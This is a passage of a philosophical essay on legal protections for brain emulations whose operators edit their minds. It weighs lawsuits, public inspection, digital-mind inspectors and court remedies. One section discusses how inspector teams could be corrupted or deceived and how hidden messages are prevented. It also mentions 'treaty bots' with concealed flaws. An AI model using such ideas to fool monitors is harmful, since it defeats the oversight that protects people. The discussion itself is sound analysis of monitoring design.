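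Competition most clearly fails to protect an emulation whose operator has already edited her to be content. She would see no reason to switch, and might cancel her protection to save money. Operators would have a motive to do this. *Futures with Digital Minds* notes that companies may train digital minds not to claim rights or experiences, to avoid regulators and public controversy. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* warns that cheap interface changes could make digital minds seem happy without affecting whether they are. An operator could edit an emulation either to seem happy or to be happy, and she would not complain in either case.

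Chomanski proposes letting third parties sue on behalf of emulated animals, which can't sign contracts or apply for citizenship. Anyone with legal standing could sue and keep some of the damages. The same rule could protect the accountant without requiring her to earn money, move or complain.

Chomanski acknowledges that the proposal would give would-be plaintiffs a financial interest in abuse. Someone who discovered an edit in January might wait until December to sue so that the damages would grow. He suggests that companies selling liability insurance to the makers of emulations could help limit this temptation. Courts could also pay a fixed reward for the first report of an edit. They would need to approve any settlement, or a plaintiff might take the money and leave the accountant's edit in place.

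| Protection | Emulation with no income | Emulation that can't leave | Emulation edited to be content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the hardware | Someone else must pay | Helps if the host's staff have no access | She might hand over control |
| Protection agency | She can't pay | The agency needs a court to open the door | She wouldn't hire one |
| Chosen citizenship | She brings in no tax | The host decides where she runs | She sees no reason to move |
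| Third-party lawsuit | Works if damages cover the cost | Works if outsiders can see the records | Works, but she may oppose it |
| Public inspection | Works if taxpayers pay | Works | Works if it doesn't wait for a complaint |

Competition between countries could also weaken protection. Chomanski worries that governments might narrow their definition of abuse to attract research on emulations, and says he isn't sure how to solve this. A country might well earn more from one large hosting company than from a million emulations on subsistence wages. *Ten arguments* cites such races to the bottom as a reason for governments to penalise developers that drop protections. It also points out that protecting digital minds may not be cheap, even though copying them will be, so a state that promised to protect them all would have to limit how many were made.

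### Public institutions that people can challenge

Republican political theorists would keep public institutions and make them accountable. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in certain of the other's choices at will and with impunity. Encryption could reduce an operator's ability to interfere, and prosecution could stop it from interfering with impunity. But a regulator with access to the accountant's files could also dominate her.

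The republican answer, as Chomanski presents it, is to give citizens an effective way to contest officials' decisions. If a regulator cleared a host that had edited a thousand people, citizens could demand the regulator's reasons and challenge the decision. Chomanski doubts this would work, because most voters know little about even basic policy. Staying uninformed is rational for them, since one vote rarely changes anything. They would have even less reason to investigate how well the government protected emulations, and might not care.

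This is a good objection to relying on elections, but a legal challenge doesn't need a majority. One charity with a competent lawyer could take the regulator to court even if everyone else ignored the case. The emulations would have the strongest motive to complain, and a right of appeal would probably serve them better than a vote. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy has to restrict the copying or give up one person, one vote. Otherwise a host could copy a contented emulation a million times and have the copies vote to abolish inspections. A million identical complaints would carry no more weight in an appeal than one good complaint.

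Chomanski could fairly reply that customers have more reason than voters to learn whether their protection works. But a customer whose code has been edited may be the least likely to notice that the protection has failed. The best arrangement is probably a public minimum that covers everyone, with private agencies for those who want more and can pay. Chomanski's position allows this, since he doesn't dismiss the republican answer.

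### Inspectors inside private computers

Lawsuits and appeals are useless if nobody outside can find out what was done to an emulation. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers, because someone could imprison, manipulate or murder a digital mind there without anyone else seeing it. They suggest that emulations may need something like child protective services.

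To limit the intrusion, they imagine an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access to the computer, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Shulman described a version of this in 2010 for treaties between countries that didn't trust each other. Each side would contribute copies to a joint team, which would work inside an open-source program that shielded it from tampering. Every member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide secrets in them, and the members would regularly return to saved states.

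A similar team could inspect the accountant's host. The regulator, the host and an organisation of emulations might each choose one member. The team would compare her files with the record of permitted changes and, at a fixed time, send one of three messages: nothing found, violation found, or inspection incomplete. The message would reveal almost nothing about her private life. But it wouldn't be enough to convict anyone, so the team would need to leave encrypted evidence that a court could open.

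If the inspectors were emulations, returning them to a saved state would erase part of their lives, a smaller version of the partial death that Sandberg described in Live Science. It would also be an edit, so it would need their consent, and an inspector who agreed beforehand might later see something she didn't want to forget. A program with no experiences would avoid these problems and could probably handle most checks of the records.

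Dvorsky's list of rights, which he dates to his 2010 talk and repeats in Gizmodo, includes a right to conceal one's "internal mental states". An inspector with full access would override that right. Discarding the inspector's memories keeps the accountant's secrets from leaving the computer, but someone has still read them. Most people would object if a stranger read their letters and then took a pill to forget them, though they would object more if the stranger published them.

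The two rights conflict less if inspectors begin with hashes, attestation reports and signed permissions, which reveal little about what anyone is thinking. They should read the accountant's mind only if those records show a gap, and then only the parts that someone may have altered. An edit might make her refuse inspection, so she should be able to say in advance who may look and when. Without such an instruction, inspectors should need a warrant based on specific evidence, because a government that routinely read everyone's thoughts to catch unlawful edits would also learn which citizens it might want to edit.

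Owning the hardware shouldn't exempt anyone from inspection. An emulation that owned its computer could keep an unwilling copy of itself there and edit that copy as easily as any company could.

A host that wanted to hide something from inspectors could also edit them. The shielding that Shulman describes might prevent this during an inspection, but an inspector could already be corrupt when it arrived. Bostrom and Shulman suggest publishing the inspector's source code so that everyone can check how it works. If the inspector is an emulation, this would reveal only the simulator program, not her loyalties. Publishing her brain model as well wouldn't help, because nobody could read her loyalties in it, and a host could use it to run copies of her and practise deceiving them.

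Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements. If two rivals build one together, the more skilled side might hide a flaw that the other can't detect. It may be safer for the less skilled side to design the bot and the more skilled side to examine it. By the same reasoning, representatives of emulations would design the inspector, and the hosts would check that it didn't leak their secrets. The representatives would need to be able to build an inspector that works.

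Mixed teams offer further protection. If each of three inspectors independently has a one in ten chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is one in a thousand. Three copies of one inspector would not reduce the risk this way, because they would all share whatever corrupted the original. A corrupt inspector could also raise false alarms, so after an alarm a different team should inspect again before anyone is punished.

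### After an unlawful edit

Suppose an inspection reveals that the operator edited the accountant a year ago, removing her wish to join the competitor and making her devoted to the firm. A week before the edit, she had signed a statement saying that if anyone ever changed her loyalties, she wanted to be restored, whatever she said afterwards. The operator still has her saved state from the night before the edit.

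She now runs a team at the firm, has close friends there, and has helped her daughter through a divorce. She says she is glad about the change and refuses to be restored, although the woman in the saved state would have demanded it.

A court could order compensation, a reversal that undoes only the edit, or a restoration that replaces the emulation's whole current mind with an earlier saved state.

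Compensation is the easiest remedy to carry out, but it may not deter anyone. If the edit earned the firm $50,000 and the firm had a one in five chance of getting caught, any award below $250,000 would leave such edits profitable on average. The court also shouldn't base the award on how much the emulation minds the edit, because the edit itself stopped her from minding.

Reversing an edit is difficult once the emulation has lived with it for a year. Suppose a synapse had a strength of 6 mV, the operator reduced it to 4 mV, and experience has since raised it to 5 mV. Restoring it to 6 mV would erase what she learned there during the year. Adding back the 2 mV the operator removed would give 7 mV, which assumes that she would have learned exactly the same things without the edit. She would also wake up wanting to leave a firm where she had spent a year building a life.

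Restoration would bring back the earlier woman exactly, but everything since would be lost, including what she did for her daughter. Shulman suggests that people who care mainly about psychological similarity might not mind being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before. To them it might be no worse than forgetting a night of carousing. Losing a year is much worse, and the loss grows while the court deliberates. If she runs at 100 times human speed, a four-day hearing adds more than another year, so the court should offer to pause her.

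The five grounds for the right support different responses to a violation. Under the equal protection argument, a court should do for a manipulated emulation what it would do for a human. If an employer had secretly drugged a woman into loyalty and she was now competent and happy, a court could punish the employer and offer her treatment, but it would have no good reason to force treatment on her just to restore her old opinions. Humans don't have saved states, however, so the comparison doesn't show what a court should do with an emulation's.

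The argument about reasons counts against both the original edit and a forced restoration, since each would bypass her judgement. It supports showing her the evidence and her own signed statement, then letting her think about them with an adviser who has no connection to the firm. Her answer would still be suspect, because she would still have the loyalty the operator gave her when she weighed the evidence. If the operator had also made her unable to think critically about the firm, there would be a good case for removing that block and then asking her again.

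If the accountant owns herself, the operator took something that belonged to her and should offer to give it back. She can decline, because on most views of identity she is still the same person and therefore still the owner. Her ownership is also a reason for the firm to hand over whatever it earned from the edit, even if she feels no loss.

If only welfare matters, it is probably better to leave her as she is, because she is happy and restoration would destroy a year that she values. Restoration would be better if the edit had made her miserable. The welfare of future victims also matters. If contentment always protected an edit from reversal, operators would make sure that every victim was content. Heavy penalties could deter operators without taking the year from her.

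Republicans would care most about the operator's power. They would immediately end the operator's access to the emulation's files and move her to a host she could leave, even if she liked the edit. They would also want her to be able to appeal against restoration, since a court that could rewrite her without challenge would have the same kind of power over her as the operator had.

None of these grounds strongly supports restoring the accountant by force. Her signed statement is the best argument for it, but the statement would take away her power to refuse, which Sun thinks an earlier self has no authority to do. The saved-state veto also offers little support, because it relied on a short trial that both versions remembered accepting. If she is competent and still refuses after seeing the evidence, the court should let her stay as she is.

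The court still needn't let anyone delete the saved state. It could order the firm to pay for a second computer and start the earlier accountant there. If Parfit is right that replication is about as good as ordinary survival, the earlier woman would get most of what she wanted, and the present one would keep her year. The case for this would be even stronger if the edit had replaced most of her mind, since overwriting the present woman might then kill one person to bring back another.

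But there would now be two women who remembered raising the same daughter, and only one would have her job, her home and her friends. The woman who signed the statement asked to be restored, but she may never have imagined waking up as the second accountant. Unless there is good evidence that she would have accepted this, the court should keep the saved state paused, somewhere the firm can't reach it. Anyone who writes such a statement should therefore say whether they would want to wake up if someone else were already living their life.
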